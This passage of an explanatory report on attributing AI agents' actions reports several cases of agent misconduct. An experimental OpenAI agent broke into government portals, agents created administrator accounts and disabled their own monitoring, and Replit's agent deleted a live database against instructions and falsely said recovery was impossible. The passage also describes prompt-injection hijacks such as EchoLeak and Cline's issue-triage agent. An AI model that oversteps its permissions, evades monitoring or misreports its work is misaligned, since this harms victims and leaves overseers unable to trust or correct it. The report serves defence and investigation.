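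| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder has access to Salesloft's account on GitHub |
| 8 to 18 August | The thieves use Drift's tokens to export data from Salesforce |
| 9 August | They use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens |
| 28 August | Google confirms the email access and warns that every token connected to Drift may be compromised |
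| September | Salesloft reports the GitHub break-in |

The chat agent took no part in the thefts, so its conversations would not have helped an investigator. Salesforce's logs recorded the activity under Drift's identity. Google told customers to look for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user", the account through which Drift used Salesforce. Someone who checked only the account name would have seen an approved supplier's tool reading customer records, as it was supposed to.

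Other log fields held better clues. Google published 20 network addresses the thieves had used, and 18 were exits from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from and that a sales tool has little reason to use. Google also published four user-agent strings, the labels that programs send to identify themselves. Two belonged to common Python software, so they were weak evidence without a suspicious address. The thieves had deleted their query jobs from Salesforce, but the logs survived, and customers could ask Salesforce for the exact queries.

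This evidence showed that somebody other than Drift had used the tokens, but not who. Google calls the intruder UNC6395, a label for a set of related activity, not a known group. A group calling itself "Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters" claimed responsibility, but ThaiCERT's *Data Leak in Salesloft Drift Traced to GitHub Breach* notes that nobody had verified the claim. Criminal groups have reason to exaggerate, so the claim is weak without technical evidence.

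Tracing the theft to its origin took longer than stopping it. Mandiant found that the intruder had entered Salesloft's GitHub account in March and spent months exploring Salesloft's and Drift's systems, according to The Record. How the intruder gained access to the account was still unknown in September, The Hacker News reported.

The thieves also searched the stolen data for more credentials, including passwords and long-lived AWS keys, which customers had presumably pasted into support cases. If the thieves later used one of those keys, its owner's AWS log would show a valid key but no connection to a chat agent. Larsen and colleagues therefore advised companies to search their own Salesforce records for secrets and replace any they found.

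None of this depended on Drift's use of AI, which supports the view that stolen agent identities are largely an old problem.

### Hijacked agents: one demonstration and one attack

EchoLeak is the best-known example of a flaw that would have let outsiders hijack an agent inside a company. Researchers at Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot and published their findings in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question from the employee, it could leak material from the employee's files and messages. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

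Copilot retrieves material using the permissions of the person who asks, so such a leak would have occurred under the employee's identity. An investigator would have had to find the email among everything Copilot had retrieved. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the researchers published it, and said the flaw hadn't affected any customers. EchoLeak shows that the attack was possible in a widely used product, but not that anyone suffered a loss.

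A case from February 2026 did lead to harm. Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, used another AI agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, where anyone could post one. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that hostile text in a report's title could redirect the sorting agent, and that an attacker could then steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software. He made this public on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable agent soon afterwards, but one of its publishing tokens remained valid.

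On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours it was available. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the attack did much less damage than malicious software could have done.

Cline's case combines hijacking and theft. The attacker got in through the sorting agent and then used a stolen token to publish the release, so the publishing record showed a valid Cline credential. Users could see within hours that the release was unauthorised because it installed something Cline had never included. Working out how the attacker had got the token was easier than usual because Khan had already described the route in public. He said that someone else had found his test of the flaw and used it against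 Cline. Without his work, investigators would have started with a valid token and many possible ways it could have leaked.

The operations agent that sent out contract 0381 was doing much the same job as Cline's sorting agent, reading messages from strangers while it had access to something valuable. But the theft of a single contract is harder to notice, because it doesn't leave a strange program on 4,000 computers as the Cline attack did.

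### An agent without an attacker: the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it had difficulty finding them and broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the government agency Services Australia.

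Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
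| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the flaw exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security agencies know by about this date | 92 |

The published timeline shows no alert at Services Australia before OpenAI's email. OpenAI found the breach because the Hugging Face intrusion had prompted it to review its billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. It appears that nobody knew about the breach for about the first 54 days, and that OpenAI then knew for 29 days while the victim did not. Better logs might have shortened the first period, but the second was a failure to disclose the breach. OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours.

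The agent, which had no stolen password or key for the portal, had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through a public interface. The server presumably read its own files under its own identity, much as the compiler overwrote the billing file in the original confused deputy case. Knowing which credential was used would not have helped trace the agent, and the portal's best evidence would have been the web requests.

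OpenAI's review found activity on three more Australian government sites. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes the company's description of all four:

| Organisation | How the agents got access | What they retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | A flaw in a public interface | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Credentials that its public mapping tool supplies to web browsers | Configuration, operational jobs and logs, and website metadata |
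| Victorian Department of Health | An access key that someone had left exposed | Reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Outside browsing and download services, and direct requests for chart data | Aggregate statistics that appear to have been public |

OpenAI says the agents did not access any individual medical or crime records. None of these routes required an agent to identify itself as OpenAI's. A log would have shown use of the Victorian key under the account it belonged to, and the outside services could have appeared as the source of the institute's traffic. A victim can therefore find it as hard to identify an agent with no attacker behind it as to identify an attacker using someone else's credentials.

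OpenAI's records established who was responsible because they linked the activity to a particular model and task. Services Australia could confirm that the flaw existed, but that doesn't prove what the agent did with it in June. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but on 28 September it said in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the model had retrieved some. A victim who believed the email might have left those credentials in use.

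The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. Because of this, and because officials were unsure how new the incident was, its wider consequences got little early attention. The government plans to create an AI safety regulator in response, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

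### Why an agent's own account isn't a reliable record

Investigators can ask an agent what it did, but its answers may be false, as the Replit case of July 2025 shows. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no further changes. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data by returning to an earlier version, but he tried this and it worked.

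There was little doubt about who had acted, because Lemkin was the only user and was watching. The state of the database showed what had happened, and the backup showed that the data was not permanently lost. If he had relied on the agent's answer, he might have given up on recovering it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes a more recent case in which an OpenAI agent falsely denied an action it had taken.

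These answers need not involve an intention to deceive. When someone asks an agent why it did something, the model generates an explanation from the text in its context, which usually includes the record of its earlier steps. It may have no better access to the cause than an investigator reading the same transcript, and it may have worse access if the runtime has shortened or discarded part of the record. Confessions have the same limitation. Replit's agent also said that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence of what caused it to delete the database, since a person who had deleted one might plausibly write the same thing.

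An agent's account of its own actions is even less reliable while it is still under an attacker's influence, as the replies in Dziemian and colleagues' competition showed. For example, the operations agent's summary of its night's work might report that it triaged forty tickets but leave out the contract.

The agent's explanation of its actions can still give investigators a lead, for example by mentioning a ticket they can read. But they need to corroborate the explanation with another system's records, such as the storage service's log of the file read or the mail server's copy of what the agent sent. Reasoning recorded during the run is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, although it has the limits that METR's reviewers encountered in the Hugging Face case.

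### Attackers who run their own agents

Some reported "AI attacks" on cloud accounts involve no agent belonging to the victim. In February 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig described a November 2025 intrusion in which an attacker gained administrative control of an AWS account in about eight minutes. The attacker started with valid credentials left in publicly accessible storage and went on to use 19 AWS identities. The logs therefore recorded the attacker's actions under the victim's own accounts and roles.

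Sysdig inferred that a language model had helped the attacker because the code appeared very quickly and included made-up account numbers and references to a software repository that didn't exist. These errors are typical of language models, but they don't identify the attacker or show how much of the attack an agent carried out alone, since a person can copy a model's code into a terminal by hand.

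Two other reports give longer times. Sygnia, a company that investigates breaches, reported a cloud intrusion that took 72 hours, and Google's threat intelligence group reported a credential harvest that took six hours. The times aren't directly comparable, because Sysdig measured how long it took to gain administrative control, while Google measured how long it took to collect credentials.

A fast attack leaves less time to trace the attacker while the intrusion is under way. AWS says that CloudTrail typically delivers log entries within about five minutes of a call, so a defender who relied on those entries during an eight-minute intrusion might have had about three minutes to read the first ones and respond. The entries would still be there afterwards, however, and an investigator could use them to follow the attacker from one identity to the next.

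These cases provide almost no information about how often attackers hijack a company's agents. From the victim's perspective, someone stole ordinary credentials and had a faster way to use them. Counting these thefts as "rogue agent" incidents would make hijacking look more common than the evidence shows.

### Incidents that nobody traced

All the cases above share one feature, which is that somebody worked out enough to write about them. How they did so varied a great deal:

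| Case | How it came to light | What could have kept it hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Investigators linked similar thefts at many companies | A thief who used one customer's token |
| EchoLeak | Researchers looked for the flaw | An attacker finding it first and using it sparingly |
| Cline | The release installed an unexpected program | A quieter change to the software |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI searched its old records | No Hugging Face intrusion to prompt the search |
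| Replit | The user was watching | An agent working unattended on data that nobody checked |

The third column is speculative, but none of its alternatives is far-fetched. If a hijacked agent made one small, permitted change for an outsider, there wouldn't be many victims and there might be no visible loss. Such a case can't appear in a collection of incident reports, even if it is common.

This bias makes it risky to compare the categories. Suppose thieves steal 100 agent identities in a year and attackers hijack another 100 agents. If investigators recognise half of the thefts but only 5% of the hijackings, the published record will contain 50 thefts and 5 hijackings, and thefts will look ten times as common as hijackings. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but the rate for hijacking is probably lower, because a thief often connects from an unfamiliar address while a hijacked agent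 connects from its usual one.

The times to discovery are also biased, because an average over known cases leaves out incidents that are still undiscovered, and those have already lasted longer than some of the known ones. Nobody reported the Medicare breach to its victim for 83 days. If OpenAI had never reviewed its old runs, the breach would have been missing from the data and wouldn't have raised the average.

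By September 2025, The Hacker News had counted 22 companies that confirmed an impact from the Salesloft Drift thefts, about 3% of the 700 or more that Google considered potentially affected. Some of the rest may have lost nothing, but others may have confirmed an impact later or told only their own customers. Even for this well-known breach, an estimate of its size based on public confirmations at the time could have been far too low.

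A run of new reports can reflect more searching as well as more incidents. After one intrusion was traced, OpenAI's review found others, and PM&C notes that OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed comparable incidents outside Australia. According to the review, AI developers have the clearest view of what their models do, and it recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits. That would help when a developer knows about an incident but delays telling the victim, as OpenAI did for 29 days. It would help less with the preceding 54 days, when apparently nobody could have reported the incident.

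## Identity controls: separate, short-lived and delegated credentials

A shared credential hid the individual runs in the Hugging Face intrusion, and stolen credentials hid the thieves in the Salesloft Drift case. Companies can reduce both problems by giving every agent run its own identity, recording who delegated the work, and making credentials expire quickly. These controls help establish which credential was used, by which run, and which principal authorised the action, but they do very little to identify the input that caused it.

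### A separate identity for each run

All runs of the operations agent share the role "ops-agent", so the log entry for contract 0381 doesn't show which run was responsible. If the company instead gave each run its own credential and its own name, such as "ops-agent/run-14", the entry would identify both, and the investigator could open run 14's transcript without comparing timestamps in two logs. A stolen credential would also be easier to spot. If run 14 ended at 03:00 and someone uses its credential to read a file at 04:00, that someone isn't run 14.

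The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies recommend that developers give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates. This alone does not let a company tell apart twenty runs of the same agent.

The agencies also recommend a trusted registry that ties each identity to its approved roles. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry, and the company should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running, which could expose a shadow agent. Naming a human owner in each entry also helps with tracing, because the investigator then knows whom to call. But the owner isn't necessarily the principal. A manager may own the operations agent while an engineer schedules its runs, and the registry doesn't show whether either of them authorised a particular file read.

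When a company retires an agent, it has to remove the identity as well as the keys. South warns that an identity may keep its registration and trust relationships after the company revokes its credentials, and so remain a dormant threat. The company should keep a record of each deleted identity so that an investigator who finds its name in an old log can tell what it was.

### How software proves what it is

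A new run must get its first credential somehow. If a developer stores a password alongside the agent, anyone who copies the password can pose as the agent. Workload identity, which assigns an identity to each running piece of software (a workload), avoids this. The best-known standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which names each workload in the form `spiffe://trust-domain/path`. The trust domain is the set of systems that rely on one issuing authority. Run 14 might be named `spiffe://example.com/ops-agent/run-14`.

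Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, explain how agents could use this approach. Their paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. In outline, a run gets its credential like this:

1. The run starts, and a credential service collects evidence about it, such as the platform it is running on and measurements of its program files.
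2. The service compares the evidence with the company's policy.
3. If the evidence passes, the service issues a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key that the run controls.
4. The service renews the credential automatically before it expires, and can check the evidence again each time.

The run can then use the key to prove its identity without sending the key to anyone. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents because they don't convey an identity, tend to last a long time and are hard to replace. Kasselman and colleagues also require that the language model never has access to the credentials, so that hostile text can't cause the model to reveal them.

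The check covers the program and its surroundings, but not how the program will behave. In *AI Identity*, a review of about 80 sources, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". Run 14 would still pass every check after reading the hostile ticket, because the ticket doesn't change any program files. Workload identity also distinguishes running processes, so if the company handles all twenty runs in one process, they will share an identity unless the company adds the run number some other way.

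### Adding the user with token exchange

Workload identity can show that run 14 made a call, but not that an engineer asked for the work. OAuth, the system that Drift used to connect to Salesforce, can carry both facts. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can exchange one token for another that suits the next service it has to call. The standard predates today's AI agents.

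The program sends its request to an authorization server, which issues tokens for the company. The request contains a subject token, representing the person on whose behalf the program is working, and may also contain an actor token, representing the program itself. The server checks both and can issue a new token that identifies both. For run 14's visit to the storage service, the contents might look like this:

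```
{
  "iss": "login.example.com",
  "aud": "storage.example.com",
  "jti": "token-7f3a",
  "exp": 1794450300,
  "scope": "files:read",
  "sub": "engineer@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ops-agent/run-14"
  }
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field names the engineer, and "act" (actor) names the run. The other fields give the issuer, the intended service, the token's own identifier, its expiry time and what it permits. The expiry time, given in seconds since the start of 1970, is 02:25 UTC on 12 November 2026. If the storage service copies the names and the identifier into its log, the entry will show which credential was used, which run used it and whose authority the run was supposed to have. Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log an identifier or a fingerprint of the token rather than the token itself, which somebody could copy from the log and use.

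Now suppose run 14 hands the file search to another agent. The search agent makes an exchange of its own and gets a token with one actor nested inside another:

```
{
  "iss": "login.example.com",
  "aud": "storage.example.com",
  "jti": "token-91c2",
  "exp": 1794450300,
  "scope": "files:read",
  "sub": "engineer@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "search-agent/run-3",
    "act": {
      "sub": "ops-agent/run-14"
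    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the call, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. An investigator can therefore read the delegation chain from the inside out, from the engineer to run 14 to the search agent. Under the standard, the storage service must ignore the earlier actors when it decides whether to allow the call, so it can refuse a call because the search agent is making it, but not just because run 14 appears in the history.

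An older service may not accept such a token. South describes a gateway that checks the detailed token and swaps it for the simple key the service expects. The storage log then shows the gateway's key, and the names of the engineer and the run appear only in the gateway's log.

### When the agent reuses the engineer's token

Many agents skip the exchange and present the user's own token. The difference in the record is one field:

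| | Reused user token | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| "sub" | engineer@example.com | engineer@example.com |
| "act" | absent | ops-agent/run-14 |
| Who appears to have read the contract | The engineer | Run 14, on the engineer's behalf |

Token exchange doesn't guarantee that the new token will name both the engineer and the agent. The actor token is optional, and if a developer leaves it out, the new token identifies only the engineer. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and say that the agent is then "indistinguishable" from the engineer to the receiving service. Even when the request includes an actor token, the authorization server's policy decides whether the new token will contain both names. A company that wants traceable agents therefore has to configure the server to require an actor token from them.

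The standard lets the engineer's token carry an optional "may_act" entry listing who is allowed to act for the engineer, and the server can check this entry before exchanging the token. The server should also authenticate the program that requests the exchange, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token can trade it for tokens to other services.

The name of the token field that identifies the agent isn't settled. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in "client_id" rather than "act". *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format because the existing specifications don't define a consistent one. Until developers agree on one, an investigator who searches only for "act" could overlook an agent that the token identifies in another field.

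### Permissions that can only narrow

A token can correctly identify everyone involved and still grant too many permissions. One sensible rule is that an agent working for a user may do only what both of them have permission to do. If U is the user's permissions and A is the agent's, the agent gets U ∩ A. A stricter version also limits the agent to S, the permissions the task needs, which leaves U ∩ A ∩ S.

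| Permission | Engineer (U) | Operations agent (A) | Both (U ∩ A) | Needed for triage (S) | Result (U ∩ A ∩ S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Read files | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Send files | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Delete files | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Change access rights | yes | no | no | no | no |

The intersection of U and A stops the engineer from using the agent to delete files. This prevents the compiler's mistake in the original confused deputy case. It doesn't prevent the theft of contract 0381, because both the engineer and the agent are allowed to read and send files. The ticket's author lacked permission but isn't named in the token, so only limits on the task itself would have blocked the theft.

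The same rule can apply to every later step. If Pₖ₋₁ is what one agent may do, and it delegates to another with permissions Bₖ for a subtask that needs Sₖ, the new agent gets:

Pₖ = Pₖ₋₁ ∩ Bₖ ∩ Sₖ

The permissions at each step of a delegation chain can never include any that the previous step lacked. If run 14 may only read tickets, a search agent working for it may only read tickets, even if that agent can read files when it works for somebody else.

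South describes two ways to enforce this. The agent can ask the authorization server for a narrower token at each step, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay. Or it can use a token that the holder can restrict without contacting the issuer, such as a Macaroon or a Biscuit. This is quicker, but cancelling such a token after several agents have passed it on is still an open problem. With ordinary token exchange, narrowing depends on the server's policy. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but the standard doesn't require each new token to be weaker than the last.

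A careless token request can also widen access. When a program requests several scopes at several services in one token, it requests every combination of them. Suppose the operations agent needs to read contracts and delete old log files. If it requests "read" and "delete" for both storage areas in one token, it gets four rights, including the right to delete contracts. Two separate tokens would give it only the two rights it needs.

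Deciding what belongs in S is harder. Somebody has to turn "triage these tickets" into a list of permissions, and Kasselman and colleagues don't cover that step in their draft. South suggests that AI could translate a plain instruction into precise rules, which ordinary software would then enforce. The translation could be wrong, but if the translation happens before the agent opens any tickets, a hostile ticket can't influence it.

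Tight limits also obstruct legitimate work. If a customer asks for a copy of a contract, run 14 can't fetch it and has to request more access. Kasselman and colleagues say that the approval has to produce a grant from the authorization server, for example through a notification on the engineer's phone, and that a click in the agent's own window isn't sufficient. The grant would give the investigator a record of who approved access and when. But South points out that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading. A record of such an approval is poor evidence that anyone meant to release contract 0381.

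None of these rules limits how much an agent can access in total. An agent with permission to read customer files for its task may read one contract or all of them, and each call passes the same check. Surapani and colleagues call limits on the total "aggregation bounds" and list them as one of the two main remaining gaps in agent authorisation, along with enforcing rules while an agent is running.

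### How much can happen before a token expires

An agent that makes five calls a second can make 4,500 calls (5 × 900 seconds) before a 15-minute token expires.

| Token lifetime | Calls at five a second | Average calls left if a thief takes the token at a random moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 300 | 150 |
| 15 minutes | 4,500 | 2,250 |
| 1 hour | 18,000 | 9,000 |

These lifetimes are all realistic. Jones and colleagues use one-minute and one-hour tokens in their examples. Cutting the lifetime from an hour to 15 minutes prevents three quarters of the calls but still leaves time to read 4,500 contracts, and a thief's program may work much faster than the agent did. The theft of contract 0381 took one read, which even the one-minute token would have allowed.

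For this reason South considers expiry times poorly suited to fast agents and suggests also limiting the number of operations. If run 14 has forty tickets to read, its credential could allow fifty reads. A thief could then make at most fifty reads, however quickly, and the company would notice if the agent ran out early. This limit would also put a crude cap on the total that Surapani and colleagues worry about.

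Expiry times matter more because cancelling a token is unreliable. The exchange standard creates no lasting link between the old and new tokens, so cancelling the engineer's token doesn't necessarily cancel run 14's. Delegation can also extend access beyond the original token's expiry. If run 14's token expires at 02:25 and the server gives every new token a full 15 minutes, the search agent could get one at 02:24 that works until 02:39. The server can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the one it was exchanged for, as with the two example tokens above, which expire together. Standards exist for broadcasting a cancellation to every affected service, but South describes the problem as "largely unsolved" for long chains.

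Scheduled work is also difficult, because the engineer is probably asleep when run 14 starts. Jones and colleagues let the server issue a refresh token in such cases, which a program can use to get new access after the original credential expires. But the company then has to protect a longer-lived secret, which the short lifetime was supposed to avoid.

Some security teams go further and aim for zero standing privilege. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) defines this as an agent having no access between tasks. The agent gets access for a specific task and loses it when the task ends. This makes the agent's actions easier to trace if the company records each grant and the reason for it. If a program approves every request automatically, the record shows only that the agent requested access.

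### What Microsoft, AWS and Google offer

Microsoft built Entra Agent ID, which gives AI agents their own accounts, around several of these ideas. It became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026), a summary of a walkthrough by a Microsoft product manager. Microsoft says every agent identity must have at least one sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. Entra can therefore supply the human owner that a registry needs, though a group's name is less useful than a person's. A new agent starts with limited permissions, and the agent, its owner or its sponsor can request more.

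These identities have no credentials of their own. Microsoft attaches the credentials to a blueprint, a template that several agents can share, and permissions granted to the blueprint pass to all of its agents. This makes many agents easier to manage, but someone who stole the blueprint's credential could presumably get tokens for any agent built from it. The thief's actions would then appear in the log under the identity of an agent that had done nothing.

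Microsoft acknowledges that the activity logs for Microsoft Graph, its interface to data such as email and files, don't distinguish agents from other identities. An agent acting under its own identity appears as an application, and one with a user account appears as a user. An investigator has to look up the identifier in Entra's sign-in logs to learn that it belongs to an agent. Entra also assigns identities to agents rather than to individual runs, so a company needs another way to tell simultaneous runs apart.

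On AWS, a company can get a similar result by giving each agent its own role and using the session names and source identity described earlier. These features all predate agents. On Google Cloud, the company can replace Vertex AI's shared default identity with a separate account for each agent.

Other vendors sell parts of the solution. For example, HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used program for storing secrets, can now issue SPIFFE identities. But Otsuka and colleagues found no product that covers an agent from registration to accountability for its behaviour, and the products they reviewed use incompatible credential formats. An agent that works with two suppliers may therefore need two identities, which an investigator would have to match to the same agent.

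### Standards and official advice

Work at the IETF is active but unfinished. The IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting on workload identity, record an editor of Kasselman's draft complaining about a tendency to invent new "AI" protocols and arguing that AI is software, so standards writers should look for the few pieces that existing standards lack. The working group later adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and in September 2026 a version under the group's own name replaced it. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has given final approval. API Evangelist, a site that follows such standards, notes that none of the group's documents had yet become a published standard, although the main architecture draft had gone through eight revisions since April 2024.

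NIST is at an earlier stage. Otsuka and colleagues classify its concept paper as a useful direction without guidance that anyone could implement.

The six agencies give the most concrete official advice, though it is a list of practices and not a technical standard. Several of their recommendations would leave evidence for an investigator:

| Recommendation | Evidence it could provide |
|---|---|
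| Separate keys or certificates for each agent | Which agent's credential acted |
| A registry that the company checks against running agents | Whether the credential belongs to a known agent |
| Credentials that expire when the job is complete | Which job the credential was for |
| Just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions | When the agent received access to do it |
| An expiry time and a recorded chain of grants for delegation | Who passed authority to whom |
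| Proof that an agent is running unmodified code | Whether someone had altered the program |

The agencies also say an agent shouldn't be able to change its own privileges. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they created an administrator account for themselves. They also extended the chain of delegation without any person approving the later steps. Recording the chain is useful only if agents can't act outside it.

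### When the agent with the valid identity has been hijacked

Suppose the company had adopted nearly everything above, but had let triage runs read and send files, because tickets often ask for documents. Run 14 has its own identity, a named owner and a 15-minute token. It reads the hostile ticket at 02:14, opens contract 0381 and sends it out. The log now contains this:

| Attribution question | Evidence | Answered? |
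|---|---|---|
| Which credential acted? | Token 7f3a | Yes |
| Which agent run used it? | ops-agent/run-14 | Yes |
| Which principal authorised the action? | The engineer delegated file reading to the run | Partly |
| Which input caused it? | None | No |

This entry is much more useful than the original, which identified only the credential. The investigator can stop the right run, find its transcript within minutes and start looking for the ticket. But the entry still doesn't name the attacker, because the attacker never needed a credential. It also now puts the engineer's name next to the theft of a customer's contract, which a manager who didn't know about prompt injection could easily take as proof that the engineer had asked for the file.

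The name is still worth including despite that risk, because without it nobody could ask the engineer what the instruction was. But "sub" should never count as proof of intent. The field shows whose authority the run had, and that authority covered many files the engineer never thought about.

### Chains that cross organisations

Inside one company, a single authorization server can issue every token and track the delegation chain. This is harder when an agent delegates to another company's agent. South notes that SPIFFE depends on knowing and controlling the machines that run the software, and a supplier can't inspect its customer's machines. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no deployed standard lets anyone verify a delegation chain with several steps.

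The nested "act" fields don't solve this, because the earlier agents never signed them. IETF's *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), a draft on this weakness, points out that a service can often see the chain but has no independently signed evidence of the earlier steps. If the final issuer made a mistake or an intruder controlled it, the chain could name an agent that took no part.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose that each agent sign a proof of its own step. Every token would also carry a value that depends on all the steps so far. In simplified form, if pₖ is the proof for step k and H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, then:

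cₖ = H(cₖ₋₁, pₖ)

An auditor who has the proofs can recompute the values in order. If somebody has removed or altered a step, the results stop matching from that point on. A related IETF draft also has each agent sign its part and links the proofs in a hash chain.

Under the proposal, an agent joins the chain only when it uses its authority to call another service. If run 14 passes a token to the search agent, which leaks it without using it, the search agent won't appear in the chain. Prasad and colleagues offer an optional signed receipt for this case. Companies may also prefer not to show partners their internal agents, so the design lets them reveal the full chain, part of it or only the current agent. This protects confidential information, but a partner's investigator may see only one name and have to ask the company for the rest. The proofs must also be stored if investigators are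 to use them later.

Prasad and colleagues state that their design does not cover the safety of what the agents send each other. Even a fully verified chain would show only that run 14 delegated to the search agent, and would contain nothing about the ticket that led it to do so.

### Stolen agent identities

Anyone who holds an ordinary OAuth token can use it. If a thief copies run 14's token at 02:15, the storage service will record the thief's calls under the names of the engineer and the run until 02:25. The "act" claim adds detail to this record but does not make it more accurate.

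A better defence is to require proof that the caller has the matching private key. In one method that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the agent signs a proof for each request, containing an expiry time and details of the request. A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce the signature. Keeping the key in special hardware makes it harder to copy. An intruder who controls the machine may still be able to make the real agent sign requests, and a hijacked agent will sign them even with no intruder on the machine.

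The most damaging theft is of the issuer's signing key. Someone who has it can create tokens with any user in "sub" and any agent in "act", and every service will accept them. Such a theft is plausible, since the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion obtained a key for signing new service credentials. The best check would then be the authorization server's list of tokens it has issued, because a forged token would be missing from it as long as the intruder couldn't edit the list.

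### What anyone has measured

The available figures measure how many organisations use these controls, not how well they work. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. The survey for Aembit used a different question, so the two can't show a trend, but both suggest that separate identities are still uncommon.

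The evidence for these controls is mostly standards, product documentation and expert reasoning. Companies already use token exchange and SPIFFE for ordinary software. Signed proofs for every step of a delegation chain exist as designs. None of these sources reports a trial comparing how long investigators took to trace the same hijacked agent, or how often they blamed the wrong person, with and without separate identities.

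The closest comparison is OpenAI's experience, where METR's reviewers had to search transcripts to match messages to runs. If each run had had its own credential, the reviewers could have matched them directly from the package service's log, at least until the agents began posting without a login.

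## Audit logs that a compromised agent cannot alter

A token that names both the engineer and run 14 still doesn't identify the ticket behind the theft of contract 0381. The names are also of little use if an intruder can edit the log that contains them. A company therefore needs to record more about each action and keep the record where the agent can't change it.

### What a record of one action should contain

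A useful record connects an agent's action to the person it was working for, the text it had read, and the cloud provider's own entry for the same call. For the reading of contract 0381, it might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Principal | engineer@example.com, with the instruction "triage these tickets" |
| Agent run | ops-agent/run-14 |
| Model and configuration | Model version, standing instructions, list of available tools |
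| Tool call | Read file, 02:14:08, allowed |
| Resource | customer-files/contract-0381 |
| Authority used | Role "ops-agent", key ending 7QXA, under delegation D-212 |
| Source of the input | Tickets 1 to 27, with the sender of each |
| Trace identifier | 5c1e; AWS request number 9F04 |

The record includes the model version because a supplier may replace the model before anyone investigates, and rerunning the task on a different model is a poor test of what happened. It has a trace identifier, which is a number that every program working on the same job adds to its log entries. CloudTrail's logs don't contain this number, so the record also includes the request number that AWS returned with the file.

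If the company had kept such records on the night of the theft, an investigator could put the two logs together:

| Time | Log | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 01:58:31 | CloudTrail | AWS issues the key ending 7QXA to the scheduling server |
| 01:58:40 | Agent log | Run 14 starts with the engineer's instruction |
| 02:14:03 | Agent log | Run 14 reads ticket 27, from an outside address |
| 02:14:08 | Agent log | Run 14 requests contract 0381 |
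| 02:14:09 | CloudTrail | The role "ops-agent" reads contract 0381, request 9F04 |
| 02:14:15 | Agent log | Run 14 sends the contract to an address given in ticket 27 |

The investigator starts with the CloudTrail entry, searches the agent log for 9F04 and finds run 14. The recipient's address appears in ticket 27 but not in the engineer's instruction or any other ticket, so ticket 27 is very probably the cause, although the records prove only that the run read it before it acted. If the cause were less obvious, the investigator could use one of the tracing methods tested on injected text. The investigator still knows the thief only by an email address.

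*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field that no log entry contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule. Suppose the company requires an employee's approval before a run sends a file outside the company. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether run 14 was approved, however many entries it has.

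### Why the agent shouldn't write its own log

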